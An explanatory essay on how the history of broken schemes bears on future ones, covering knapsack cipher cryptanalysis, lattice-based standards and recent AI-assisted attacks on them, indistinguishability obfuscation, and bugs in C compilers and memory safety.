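Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published their scheme in 1978, basing it on the knapsack problem. Given a list of whole numbers, called weights, the problem is to find which of them add up to a given total. The general problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which decades of work have found none. But the problem is easy for some lists, such as 2, 3, 7, 14, 30, where each weight is larger than all the earlier ones combined. If the total is 23, we can work down from the largest weight. The 30 is too big. The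 14 must be included, because the smaller weights add up to only 12. That leaves 9, so the 7 must be included too, and the weight 2 makes up the rest.

The receiver keeps this easy list secret and publishes a disguised version. To disguise it, the receiver multiplies each weight by a multiplier, here 17, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a modulus, here 61. The results are 34, 51, 58, 55 and 22, which have no obvious pattern.

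To send the bits 10110, the sender adds the first, third and fourth public weights, which gives 34 + 58 + 55 = 147. The receiver knows that multiplying by 18 undoes multiplying by 17, because 17 × 18 = 306, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 61. The receiver multiplies 147 by 18, takes the remainder, which is 23, and uses the easy list to turn 23 back into 10110. An eavesdropper has only 147 and the public weights.

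Real keys would have had about 100 weights. According to Odlyzko's *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems*, the best general method for solving knapsack problems of that size needed around 2^50 steps, and the scheme could run more than 100 times faster than RSA, its main rival.

### Shamir's break

In 1982 Adi Shamir, one of RSA's inventors, showed how to read the messages without solving the general knapsack problem. Let *a* be a public weight, *b* the secret weight behind it, *M* the modulus and *U* the number that undoes the multiplier. Multiplying *a* by *U* gives *b* plus some whole number *k* of copies of *M*. Dividing by *aM* gives

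*U*/*M* − *k*/*a* = *b*/(*aM*)

The right-hand side is tiny when *b* is small, so the fractions *k*/*a* for the smallest secret weights all lie just below the same number. In the example that number is 18/61, or about 0.2951.

| Secret weight *b* | Public weight *a* | Copies of the modulus *k* | *k*/*a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 10 | 0.2941 |
| 3 | 51 | 15 | 0.2941 |
| 7 | 58 | 17 | 0.2931 |
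| 14 | 55 | 16 | 0.2909 |
| 30 | 22 | 6 | 0.2727 |

The attacker knows only the second column, but at realistic sizes fractions so rarely agree this closely that the agreement nearly always determines the values of *k*. Shamir noticed that a recent algorithm by Hendrik Lenstra could find these values in polynomial time, meaning the work grows only as a fixed power of the key size. The attacker has to guess which five public weights came from the smallest secret ones, but *n* weights allow only about *n*^5 possibilities.

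The attacker doesn't need the receiver's numbers, because any ratio close enough to *U*/*M* will work. In the example, multiplying by 23 with a modulus of 78 turns the public weights into 2, 3, 8, 17, 38, which is another easy list. It also turns the total 147 into 27, which is 2 + 8 + 17, so the attacker recovers the same message.

Longer keys did not make the scheme secure. Lagarias proved that, if the ciphertext stays a fixed number of times longer than the message, the share of keys that escape one version of the attack shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by *n*. Ernest Brickell broke the version that disguised the list several times over. In *Cryptanalytic Attacks on the Multiplicative Knapsack Cryptosystem*, Odlyzko (1984) broke simple variants of a second Merkle–Hellman scheme and a signature scheme of Shamir's. According to Odlyzko's survey, the attacks on the disguised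 lists worked because multiplying and taking remainders never completely hides the easy list.

### Attacks that ignored the disguise

A designer could respond by inventing a better disguise. Brickell, and separately Jeffrey Lagarias and Andrew Odlyzko, then found attacks that did not use the disguise.

The Lagarias–Odlyzko attack turns the problem into one about a lattice, the set of points reachable by adding and subtracting whole copies of some starting vectors. For the example, the attacker writes down one vector for each public weight, such as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, −34) for the first, and a last vector (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 147) for the total. Adding the vectors for the first, third and fourth weights to the last one gives (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0), whose first five entries are the message. That vector and its negative are the shortest nonzero vectors in this lattice, so anyone who can find the shortest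 vector can read the message.

Whether this works depends on the density of the knapsack, which is the number of weights divided by the length in bits of the largest. When density is low, the weights are large and few combinations of them cancel out, so the message is usually the shortest vector. Lagarias and Odlyzko proved this for most random knapsacks with density below about 0.646. The standard Merkle–Hellman scheme had a density of about 0.5. Later work raised the bound to about 0.941, as Brian LaMacchia (1993) described in a mailing-list message. Designers couldn't increase the density without limit, because above 1 two different messages can have the same total.

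These proofs assume that the attacker can find the shortest vector, and nobody had an efficient method guaranteed to do so. But an algorithm by László Lovász did far better in practice than it was guaranteed to. Odlyzko concluded that anyone judging a knapsack cipher should assume that attackers can find shortest vectors efficiently.

In *A Knapsack Type Public Key Cryptosystem* (1985), Benny Chor and Ronald Rivest pointed out that this attack threatened more than earlier ones because it assumes nothing about how a scheme was built, so it might apply to any knapsack cipher. Their own scheme avoided both kinds of attack. They built the weights from arithmetic in a finite field instead of a disguised easy list, and one set of parameters they suggested had 197 weights of about 183 bits each, for a density of about 1.08. With these parameters, each message was encrypted as a sum of exactly 24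 weights, which prevented the ambiguity that high density would otherwise cause.

Chor–Rivest was still unbroken when Odlyzko wrote the survey, but in 1998 Serge Vaudenay broke it for all the parameters its designers had suggested. His algebraic attack exploited smaller fields inside the large one. Chor and Rivest had chosen fields in which the receiver could feasibly compute the weights, and those fields also had the subfields Vaudenay needed.

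### Why cryptographers distrusted the family

Cryptographers had doubts about knapsacks from the start, and Odlyzko's survey gives several reasons besides the breaks. NP-completeness, which had made the scheme look safe, concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and many NP-complete problems are easy on average. Gilles Brassard had also proved a result suggesting that breaking a cipher like Merkle–Hellman was probably easier than solving the general knapsack problem.

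Another worry was that encryption consisted only of addition. In the example, 51 and 55 are the only odd public weights, so the odd total 147 shows that exactly one of them is in the sum. Nobody found a way to exploit this leak, but cryptographers thought a good cipher shouldn't have one.

It was also easy to design an insecure knapsack cipher that looked secure. Suppose that each secret weight is double the one before. Each public weight is then either double the previous one or double it minus the modulus. An attacker who subtracts twice each public weight from every other public weight will get the same number repeatedly, which reveals the modulus.

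Some of these doubts applied to other ciphers as well. But by 1988, when Chor and Rivest published *A Knapsack-Type Public Key Cryptosystem Based on Arithmetic in Finite Fields*, several knapsack ciphers had been broken, while nobody knew an efficient attack on RSA and its relatives. The breaks also had an explanation. A receiver needs an easy way to decrypt, and most designers provided one by disguising an easy list, but the disguise leaked information about the list. This explanation is a much better basis for predicting the next break than a count of broken schemes, and the prediction did well. Chor–Rivest is a partial exception because it was broken for a different reason, which this explanation alone gave no grounds to expect.

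### Lattice-based encryption

The induction fails if the family includes everything built on similar mathematics. Several encryption schemes now rest on a problem called learning with errors, which *TAPAS* (2025) describes as recovering a secret list of numbers from noisy sums. Suppose the secret is (3, 5) and all arithmetic uses remainders after dividing by 17. For the published pair (4, 7), the correct sum is 4 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 47, which leaves a remainder of 13. The receiver adds a small random error, say 1, and publishes 14. Without errors, anyone could recover the secret from a few such equations using school algebra. With errors, the usual elimination steps multiply them until the answer can no longer be recovered.

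In the basic scheme, which Oded Regev published in 2005, the sender encrypts a bit by adding up a random selection of the published equations, much as in a knapsack cipher. To send a 1, the sender also adds about half the modulus. The receiver uses the secret to calculate the expected sum and checks whether the difference is close to zero or to half the modulus. An attacker can try to recover the secret by looking for short vectors in a lattice, the same task that broke the knapsack ciphers. The lattice has around a thousand dimensions for the smallest standard version, compared with about a hundred for the knapsacks.

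Besides the larger size, another difference is that there is no easy list to uncover, because the receiver decrypts with the secret and the smallness of the errors. Two proofs also address the worry that typical keys might be easy to break even if the hardest ones aren't. Miklós Ajtai showed in 1996, for a related problem, that a method for solving random cases could be used to solve the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. Regev proved a similar result for learning with errors, using a quantum algorithm for the conversion. Neither proof shows that the hardest cases are hard, or how large a key has to be.

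Public-key ciphers based on adding up public numbers therefore didn't have to be weak, though weakness was close to inevitable in those that disguised an easy list. The many broken Merkle–Hellman variants shared one flaw, so they counted as many cases against that design but perhaps only one or two against the wider class. Designers of program obfuscation also succeeded after a similar run of breaks by changing the underlying mathematics. Odlyzko's advice about short vectors was sound for knapsacks, but anyone who had applied it to lattices of every size would have rejected the lattice-based schemes before they existed.

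### The standards in December 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its first lattice-based standards in 2024: ML-KEM, for agreeing on a secret key, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. They are meant to replace systems such as RSA, which a large quantum computer could break. ML-KEM now protects about 70% of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet company, usually alongside an older algorithm (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

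Two announced breaks have failed. *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024) reports a claimed fast quantum algorithm for learning with errors, which its inventor withdrew the same month after other researchers found a bug. *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* (2026) reports that two experts found fatal flaws in another attempt. Known attacks have nonetheless become more efficient. Bernstein (2025), a cryptographer and persistent critic of the standard, wrote that one type of attack on Kyber, the design behind ML-KEM, had improved by more than 10 bits, a factor of over 1,000, and argued that Kyber's original security claims no longer held.

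AI systems have since found new attacks. HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic reports that its Mythos model improved on the best known attack in 60 hours, in effect halving the strength of the keys. HAWK's designers withdrew it.

In November 2026 Anthropic published a more general result, a quantum algorithm aimed at the kind of lattice that the standards use. These lattices are structured so that a short list of numbers generates a whole block of a much larger table, which keeps keys small and calculations fast. Kyber's designers, in a passage quoted on the cr.yp.to blog (2026), had noted that the best known attacks did not use this structure, but Anthropic's algorithm does. For a fixed number of blocks, its running time is *n*^O(log *n*), where *n* is the size of each block, which grows far more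 slowly than cryptographers had expected.

The standards remain unbroken. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers who saw the work in advance, estimates that attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Stronger versions of the standards add blocks but keep *n* at 256, whereas the algorithm's advantage appears as *n* grows. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an update in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains that the number of operations rises exponentially with a power of the number of blocks, so the effect on real encryption may depend on whether someone can improve that part. CIRG expects improvements but does not know whether they will lead to an attack on the standards that needs less computation than existing attacks.

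A second line of attack, which runs on ordinary computers, is even further from practical use. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) worked with ChatGPT to derive it from OpenAI's refutation of a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculated that the underlying algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

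The family may need to be divided again, this time into structured and unstructured lattices. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Aaronson recalled seeing this risk before the result and asking in 2022 why the standards should "dance on the ledge" when a less structured problem was available, though it required larger keys. Unlike a Merkle–Hellman receiver, who couldn't decrypt without the hidden easy list, designers of lattice encryption can remove the structure and still have a working cipher.

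A lack of known attacks can also mislead. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the systems, but said that the flaws had always been in the underlying mathematics and that NIST's post-quantum standards did not share them. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that confidence should come from surviving rigorous scrutiny and adapting to new discoveries, not from an absence of attacks. By that standard, once an AI system can find in days what years of human review missed, that review counts for less and failed attacks by the same systems count for more. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices. The CIRG panel treats this as meaningful evidence for their security, and has asked AI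 companies to publish which systems resisted their models, what the companies tried and how much effort they spent.

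## Program obfuscation, where a sound scheme followed many broken ones

Attackers broke most knapsack ciphers, and the family never regained credibility. Program obfuscation also began with a run of broken schemes, but researchers eventually found one with a much firmer basis for security.

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it runs as before but nobody can work out how. Barak (2016), in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, gives the example of someone on holiday who wants a colleague to read only the emails about one urgent project. A short program could hold the decryption key, decrypt each message and display only the relevant ones. But the colleague could find the key in the program's code unless an obfuscator hid it.

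Companies have long tried to protect software by scrambling it. In Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve 'Crown Jewel' of Cryptography* (2020), the cryptographer Amit Sahai said that attackers typically broke such products within hours of release.

### The impossibility theorem of 2001

In 2001 Boaz Barak, Sahai and five other researchers proved that no obfuscator can meet the most natural definition of security. In the full version of the paper, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, call this definition a virtual black box. It requires that anything an attacker can efficiently compute from the obfuscated code could also be computed by someone who can only run the program and look at its outputs. In symbols, for every attacker *A* there must be a simulator *S*, which can only run the program, such that for every program *P*

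|Pr[*A*(*O*(*P*)) = 1] − Pr[*S*^*P* = 1]| ≤ *ε*

Here *O*(*P*) is the obfuscated program, and *ε* must shrink faster than one divided by any fixed power of the program's size.

The proof builds a program that gives itself away when someone feeds it its own code. Pick two random strings of *k* bits, *α* and *β*, and write a program with two parts:

- The lock returns *β* if its input is *α*, and zeros for any other input.
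- The checker takes the code of another program, runs that program on *α*, and returns 1 if the result is *β* and 0 otherwise.

A decoy program has the same checker but a lock that always returns zeros. Anyone who holds the code can tell the decoy from the real program by feeding the lock to the checker. The real program returns 1, and the decoy returns 0 unless *β* is all zeros. Scrambling the code doesn't prevent this, because a scrambled lock still turns *α* into *β*.

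Someone who can only run the program has no lock code to feed to the checker. They would have to guess *α*, or write a program that happens to turn *α* into *β*, and each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2^*k*. With *k* = 100, the chance that any of a trillion attempts succeeds is below 10⁻¹⁸. The code therefore reveals something that running the program does not, which violates the definition.

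The proof is more elaborate for programs that accept only inputs of a fixed size, because the obfuscated lock may be too long to feed to the checker. Barak and colleagues solved this with a checker that outputs an encrypted copy of *α* and helps the attacker run the lock on it one step at a time. They also constructed programs whose entire source code anyone can recover from any working version.

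The theorem applies to any obfuscator, whatever its method, whose output does the same job as the original program and is not vastly larger or slower. That includes obfuscators nobody has invented yet, and breaking existing products, however many, could not have established a result that general. But the theorem shows only that some programs cannot be obfuscated, and Barak and colleagues acknowledged that their examples were somewhat contrived.

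### The weaker goal that remained open

The same paper proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, an attacker who sees one of them in obfuscated form should be unable to tell which it was:

|Pr[*A*(*O*(*P*)) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*O*(*Q*)) = 1]| ≤ *ε*

The impossibility proof does not apply to this definition. The real program and the decoy give different outputs on *α*, so the definition does not require an obfuscator to hide the difference between them.

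Barak and colleagues also showed that an indistinguishability obfuscator exists if running time doesn't matter. It goes through all programs of the same size as the original in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the same function. The obfuscator therefore turns two equivalent programs of the same size into the same program, and no one can tell from the output which one it was given. This search takes far too long for any program of useful size, so the open question was whether an efficient obfuscator could be secure.

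The weaker goal can still protect secrets. Suppose a banking program contains a password, and some other program of the same size could do the same job without revealing it. The obfuscated version of the banking program must then hide the password, because otherwise an attacker could tell which of the two programs had been obfuscated. This holds even if nobody knows what the other program looks like. Even so, Oded Goldreich, one of the seven researchers, later admitted that he had been very sceptical that the notion would have applications.

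### Computing on encrypted data

The first serious candidate grew out of fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. A hospital could send encrypted records to a cloud company, which would analyze them and return an encrypted answer that only the hospital could read. Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos proposed the idea in 1978 but did not show how to build it. It was unclear whether such a scheme could be secure until Craig Gentry built the first plausible one in 2009.

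Barak explains the idea with a later, simpler design. The key is a secret list of numbers *s*, and an encryption of the number *m* is a table of numbers *A* chosen so that *As* = *ms*. If *A′* encrypts *m′* in the same way, then

(*A* + *A′*)*s* = (*m* + *m′*)*s* and *AA′s* = *mm′s*

Adding or multiplying the tables therefore adds or multiplies the hidden numbers, and any computation can be built from those two operations. The real scheme also adds small errors to protect *s*, as in learning with errors, and needs other techniques to keep these errors from growing too large during the computation.

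This is not yet an obfuscator, which has to reveal the program's answer and nothing else. Anyone could run a published encrypted program, but the answer would also be encrypted.

### The 2013 candidate and the attacks on it

Sanjam Garg, Gentry and Shai Halevi proposed a tool called a multilinear map for this kind of controlled release. It lets users add and multiply hidden numbers, up to a limit, and then test whether the result is zero. *Multilinear Attacks* (2015), the slides from a talk on early attacks, warns that "implementing 'limited leakage' is messy".

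*Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits* (Garg, Gentry and colleagues, 2013) used a multilinear map to build the first candidate indistinguishability obfuscator. The construction starts with simple programs, and a theorem from the 1980s shows how to convert each one into a sequence of small tables of numbers. The program's input determines how to multiply the tables, and one entry of the product gives the output, 0 or 1. The obfuscator publishes the tables in hidden form, so a user can multiply them and read the output with the zero test. For more complex programs, the user runs the program under fully homomorphic encryption, and the obfuscator only needs to protect the decryption step, which is simple enough for the first method.

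The security of this candidate depended on a new assumption made specifically for it. Attackers soon found that when a hidden result is zero, the maps' zero test produces a number that depends on the map's secrets. An attacker who collects enough of these numbers can set up equations and solve for the secrets.

The following table summarises the record of attacks that Albrecht and Davidson kept in *Are Graded Encoding Schemes broken yet?*. Key agreement here means that several people establish a shared secret by each publishing a single message.

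| Multilinear map | Key agreement | Obfuscators |
|---|---|---|
| GGH13, the first | Attackers broke it | Attackers broke most candidates, including the original. The original was later repaired, and one newer design survived |
| CLT13 | Attackers broke it | Attackers broke several candidates. Some repaired and alternative designs survived |
| CLT15, a repair of CLT13 | Two teams broke it in the year it appeared | None listed |
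| GGH15 | Attackers broke it | An attack broke the original design on this map, but would be fast only on a quantum computer |

*Cryptanalysis of the New CLT Multilinear Map* presents two attacks that recover all the secret parameters of the repaired version of CLT13. Coron, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Cryptanalysis of GGH15 Multilinear Maps*, then broke key agreement on GGH15, the last of the four maps.

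In October 2015, Bernstein asked in *end of the last multilinear map?* whether every proposal was now broken. Christopher Peikert, another cryptographer, replied that key agreement was broken but many obfuscators were not, because the attacks relied on published encodings of zero, which key agreement needed and those obfuscators did not. Attackers then found other sources of zeros. *Zeroizing Attacks on Indistinguishability Obfuscation over CLT13* (Coron, Lee and colleagues, 2017) attacked an obfuscated program that always outputs zero, so running the program supplied the zeros the attack needed.

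### The construction of Jain, Lin and Sahai

Huijia Lin tried to build an obfuscator from simpler maps instead of repairing the existing ones again. The degree of a formula is the largest number of variables that it multiplies together in one term, so *xy* has degree 2 and *xyz* has degree 3. In 2016 Lin showed that maps limited to degree 30 were enough. Over the next couple of years Lin, Sahai and others reduced this to degree 3. But the degree-3 maps were as insecure as the rest, and researchers knew how to build secure maps only up to degree 2.

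The researchers solved this with a compromise they thought of as degree 2.5. The map leaves some values visible, and formulas can use those freely but must have degree at most 2 in the hidden values. To build an obfuscator from such a map, the researchers still needed a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a short random string, called a seed, into a longer one that looks random. The generator's output had to have degree 2 in the hidden part of the seed.

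Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, supplied this last part. They started with an ordinary generator *G* in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed *σ*. They then published a disguised seed

*b* = *sA* + *e* + *σ*

where *A* is a public random table, *s* is a short secret list and *e* is a list of errors, nearly all of them zero. Since *b* − *sA* equals *σ* + *e*, anyone evaluating *G* can use *b* − *sA* in place of the seed, which leaves *s* as the only hidden value in the formula.

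The formula may still have a high degree in *s*, but *s* is short enough that the hidden part of the new seed can include products of its entries. For example, *s*₁*s*₂*s*₃*s*₄ has degree 4 in *s* but only degree 2 in the stored products *s*₁*s*₂ and *s*₃*s*₄. The errors in *e* make only a few output bits wrong, so a short correction, also of degree 2, can fix them.

Jain and colleagues proved that their obfuscator is secure if four assumptions hold.

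| Assumption | What it states | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| SXDH | In two groups linked by a degree-2 map, nobody can efficiently tell *g*^(*xy*) from a random element, given *g*^*x* and *g*^*y* | 2005 |
| Learning with errors | Linear equations with small errors look random | 2005 |
| Learning parity with noise, over large fields | Linear equations look random when a few have large errors and the rest have none | 2009, with roots in the 1950s |
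| Simple pseudorandom generators | Output can look random even if each bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits | 2000 |

Researchers had introduced all four assumptions for other purposes and studied them for years. According to Jain and colleagues, every earlier construction needed at least one new assumption made for obfuscation, and attackers had broken several of those. The new construction avoided the maps that kept failing and used only a degree-2 map, which cryptographers had relied on since 2000. By contrast, most designers of knapsack ciphers kept the hidden easy list and changed only its disguise.

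### What is still missing in 2026

The proof depends on the four assumptions, and nobody has proved any of them. Proving one would also prove P ≠ NP, the famous conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The theorem also needs the assumptions to hold even against attackers whose running time grows almost exponentially.

Confidence in the assumptions therefore depends on years of failed attacks, and AI may change how much confidence those years justify. The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reports that some leading cryptographers were alarmed when OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results in October 2026. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the unnamed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced that December affect any of the assumptions behind obfuscation.

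Quantum computers are a more definite threat, because a large one would break SXDH. Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh (2026), in *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions*, report that no obfuscator for general programs is known to resist quantum attack under standard assumptions. Researchers have proposed candidates, including one from 2025 that rests partly on a new assumption called Equivocal LWE, according to *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026). Attackers have broken several other new assumptions of this kind.

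Nobody has shown that a quantum-resistant obfuscator is impossible either. Under an assumption of their own, Barhoush and colleagues prove that one class of security proofs cannot work for obfuscating quantum programs, but they show that their method cannot extend to ordinary programs.

The other obstacle is the size and running time of obfuscated programs. A 2014 implementation of the early approach turned a circuit of 16 OR gates into 31 gigabytes. The constructions with the best proofs are still far from usable. In *Obfuscation* (vitalik.eth, 2026), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin writes that their running time grows faster than *λ*¹⁰, where *λ* is a measure of security that designers usually set to 100 or more. That means over 10²⁰ steps, which Buterin expects would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run.

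Faster designs offer less assurance of security. Diamond iO, which Buterin describes in *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), relies on less tested lattice assumptions and is still too slow to use. Another approach, local mixing, adds junk to a program and repeatedly swaps small pieces for equivalent ones. No proof ties its security to a well-studied problem. According to Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026), its designers hope that AI can help them get through decades of attacks and repairs in a few years. The broken candidates of the 2010s are a better precedent for these faster designs than the 2020 construction, because the faster designs also depend on ideas that few people have tried to break.

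### What an observer could have forecast in 2016

At the end of 2016, an observer had good reason to expect the next multilinear map to fail. Attackers had broken key agreement on all four existing maps, including a repair that lasted less than a year, and nobody had based an obfuscator on well-studied assumptions. An observer who forecast that obfuscation would remain impractical for another decade would also have been right.

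The record gave much less support to the claim that every efficient obfuscator must be insecure. The attacks on the four maps all exploited the same feature, the zero test, so the maps were far from independent cases. If they counted as two independent cases, the breaks would raise the chance of an intrinsic weakness only from 20% to 28%, using the same starting figures as the earlier calculation. The 2001 theorem did not raise it further, because it concerned a different goal.

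Fully homomorphic encryption offered some encouragement, since a plausible scheme had appeared 31 years after the idea was proposed. But it is a single precedent, remembered because it succeeded. It also lacked a comparable series of broken candidates, so it was evidence that a long wait does not necessarily mean impossibility, but not that a series of breaks would end. Obfuscation researchers had been attacking and repairing candidates for only about three years, a short time compared with 31.

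Experts were unsure at the time whether a sound scheme would be found. Barak wrote in February 2016 that attackers might completely break the existing schemes before his article reached print, but he hoped that cryptographers would eventually base obfuscation on a single well-studied assumption. Four years later, they based it on four such assumptions.

Lin's work was probably the most useful sign for a forecaster, because it changed what an obfuscator required of the component that kept failing. Counting broken schemes would not have revealed this change. Still, lowering the required degree from 30 to 3 didn't guarantee success, since degree 3 was no safer. The researchers were stuck there for a long time, and Sahai recalled "a graveyard filled with all the ideas that didn't work."

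## Compilers and memory errors in software

Ordinary software has a longer record of failure than knapsack ciphers or multilinear maps. Since the 1970s, testers have found flaws in nearly every large program they examined seriously. This section considers whether all software must therefore have flaws, by looking at compilers that translate programs wrongly and memory errors that let attackers take over a computer.

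### The Anderson report of 1972

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Keeping them apart, for example by running separate machines, cost about $100 million a year. The Air Force asked a panel of experts how to build systems that could stop a hostile user from reading secret files. Part of the panel's evidence came from tiger teams, which broke into systems to expose their flaws. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports that no known tiger team had failed to break in.

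The panel cautioned that these results depended heavily on who was on the team, and that if a team did fail, nobody would know whether the system was secure or the team was weak.

The panel was more confident that patching would not help. After one break-in, a manufacturer and its customer spent 10 to 15 person-years repairing a large operating system and made more than 250 changes. A second attempt to break in succeeded in less than a person-week. The panel called patching "futile" for the level of security the Air Force needed, and estimated what each alternative would cost the defender and the attacker.

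| Approach | Cost per type of system | Cost of breaking in |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system as it is | Nothing | $3,000 |
| Patch the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrite selected parts | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesign and rewrite everything | $10 million | Attack blocked |

These were rough estimates, and the last row was a forecast about unbuilt systems. But the panel also explained the failures. Designers had planned for accidents and had not expected anyone to attack. Anderson wrote in the second volume that the systems of the time gave limited protection against accidental damage and virtually none against deliberate attempts. One Honeywell operating system ran most of its code with the hardware's memory checks suspended. With its supporting software, that system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to check completely, and a mistake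 in the wrong place could give an attacker control.

The panel therefore proposed putting all the security checks in one small component. Every attempt to use a file or program would have to go through it, no program could tamper with it, and it would be small enough for people to verify in full. The panel described the problem as "neither hopeless nor solved." It expected patched systems to keep failing but thought a system with a different design could withstand attacks.

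### Eleven compilers and a random program generator

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. If it makes a mistake, a program can go wrong even though its source code is correct. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years looking for such mistakes with a tool called Csmith, which writes random programs in the language C. Each test had four steps:

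1. Csmith builds a program piece by piece, choosing variables, loops, calculations and function calls at random.
2. Several compilers translate the program.
3. A test script runs each translation, which prints a single number summarising the final values of the program's variables.
4. If the numbers differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote suggests which.

The method doesn't require knowing the correct result in advance, but it works only if each program has exactly one. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as adding 1 to the largest number a signed variable can hold, after which a compiler may do anything. In another 52 cases, the compiler may choose among several options. Two bug-free compilers could produce different results for a program that relied on any of these. Csmith therefore analyses each piece of code as it generates it, discards unsafe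 pieces, and adds checks that run with the program.

Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The five commercial compilers each did both within a few hours of testing. Most of the reports were about two free compilers, GCC (79 bugs) and LLVM (202), because their developers responded and the team spent most of its effort on them. GCC's developers classed 25 of the GCC bugs as serious enough to delay a release.

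Many of the bugs came from optimisations, which rewrite code to make it faster. An optimisation is usually safe only under certain conditions, and the most common fault was checking those conditions incorrectly. For example, a program may test whether *x* equals one constant or is less than another. If the first constant is smaller than the second, the compiler can drop the first test, because any *x* that passes it also passes the second. LLVM applied this rule to "*x* equals 0, or *x* is less than −3". The rule did not apply, because 0 is larger than −3, but LLVM compared the constants as unsigned numbers, which turns −3 into 4,294,967,293. As a result, the compiled program gave the wrong answer when *x* was 0.

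The compilers improved. Yang and colleagues used Csmith to generate a million random programs and ran them through ten versions of LLVM and eleven of GCC. The first LLVM version mistranslated about 2,000 programs per million and the last about 2, but one version in between reached 75,000. The improvement is partly an artefact of the test, because developers had fixed many of the bugs that Csmith had found.

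The compilers' errors were also unusually independent. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a test program, whereas the language models that Kim and colleagues studied often chose the same wrong answer. This is probably because most of the bugs were in code that works on a compiler's internal representation of a program, and compilers use very different representations. The failure of all eleven compilers was therefore stronger evidence than the failure of eleven near copies would have been. But the designs were still alike in that, for nearly all of them, people had decided when each optimisation was safe without having to prove it.

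### What was different about CompCert

The exception was CompCert. Its developers wrote its core in Coq, a proof assistant, which checks every step of a mathematical proof. They defined precisely what a C program means and what each processor instruction does, then proved that each stage of the translation preserves the program's meaning. A faulty safety check like LLVM's would have made the proof fail. This took a great deal of extra work. The proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

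CompCert was still one of the 11 compilers that mistranslated valid code. Yang and colleagues found six such bugs in its front end, the part that reads the source code, which the proofs did not cover. One made the compiler treat a comparison with −1 as unsigned, much like LLVM's mistake. Two other bugs arose because the mathematical description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of one instruction field. CompCert could therefore put −44,432 in a 16-bit field whose minimum is −32,768. The proof was valid, but for a processor slightly different from the real one. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected the bad instructions.

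CompCert had none of the optimisation bugs that turned up in every other compiler. Its main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proofs to cover more of that code. By early 2011 Yang and colleagues had used about six years of processor time testing the version then in development without finding a mistranslation. That doesn't show there were none, since their testing tool, Csmith, did not test some features of C, such as floating-point numbers and recursion. But Csmith had needed only hours to find mistranslations in the commercial compilers.

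After 11 failures in a row, Laplace's rule gives a 92% chance that the next compiler will fail too. That forecast would have been reasonable for another conventional compiler, but it was poor for the new version of CompCert because its developers had removed the main cause of the earlier failures. The location of CompCert's remaining bugs was more informative than their number, since all the mistranslations came from places that the proofs either left out or described wrongly.

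### Buffer overflows and careful programmers

Memory errors affect far more software than compiler bugs do. The best-known kind is the buffer overflow. Suppose a C program sets aside 16 bytes of memory for a user's name, then copies in whatever the user sends. If the user sends 40 bytes, C does not stop the copy at 16. The other 24 bytes overwrite the adjacent memory, which may include the return address, the location where the program continues after it finishes its current task. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully can make the program run instructions of the attacker's choice.

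A programmer can prevent a buffer overflow by checking the length of the data before copying it, and programmers have known about the danger for decades. The Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988, used a buffer overflow. The bugs kept appearing, partly because they can occur in so many places. If a program accesses memory in 100,000 places and its programmers get 99.99% of them right, ten errors remain, and an attacker may need only one. Whether an access is safe can also depend on code that someone else wrote in another file and later changed.

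A compiler can remove a safety check even when the check is written correctly. Yang and colleagues describe a case from Native Client, Google software for running untrusted programs in a confined space. A routine cleanup of the C code introduced a calculation that the C standard leaves undefined. The standard allows compilers to assume that such calculations never happen, so the compiler removed a check that kept untrusted programs confined. The compiler had followed the rules of the language, so fixing compiler bugs would not have prevented the removal.

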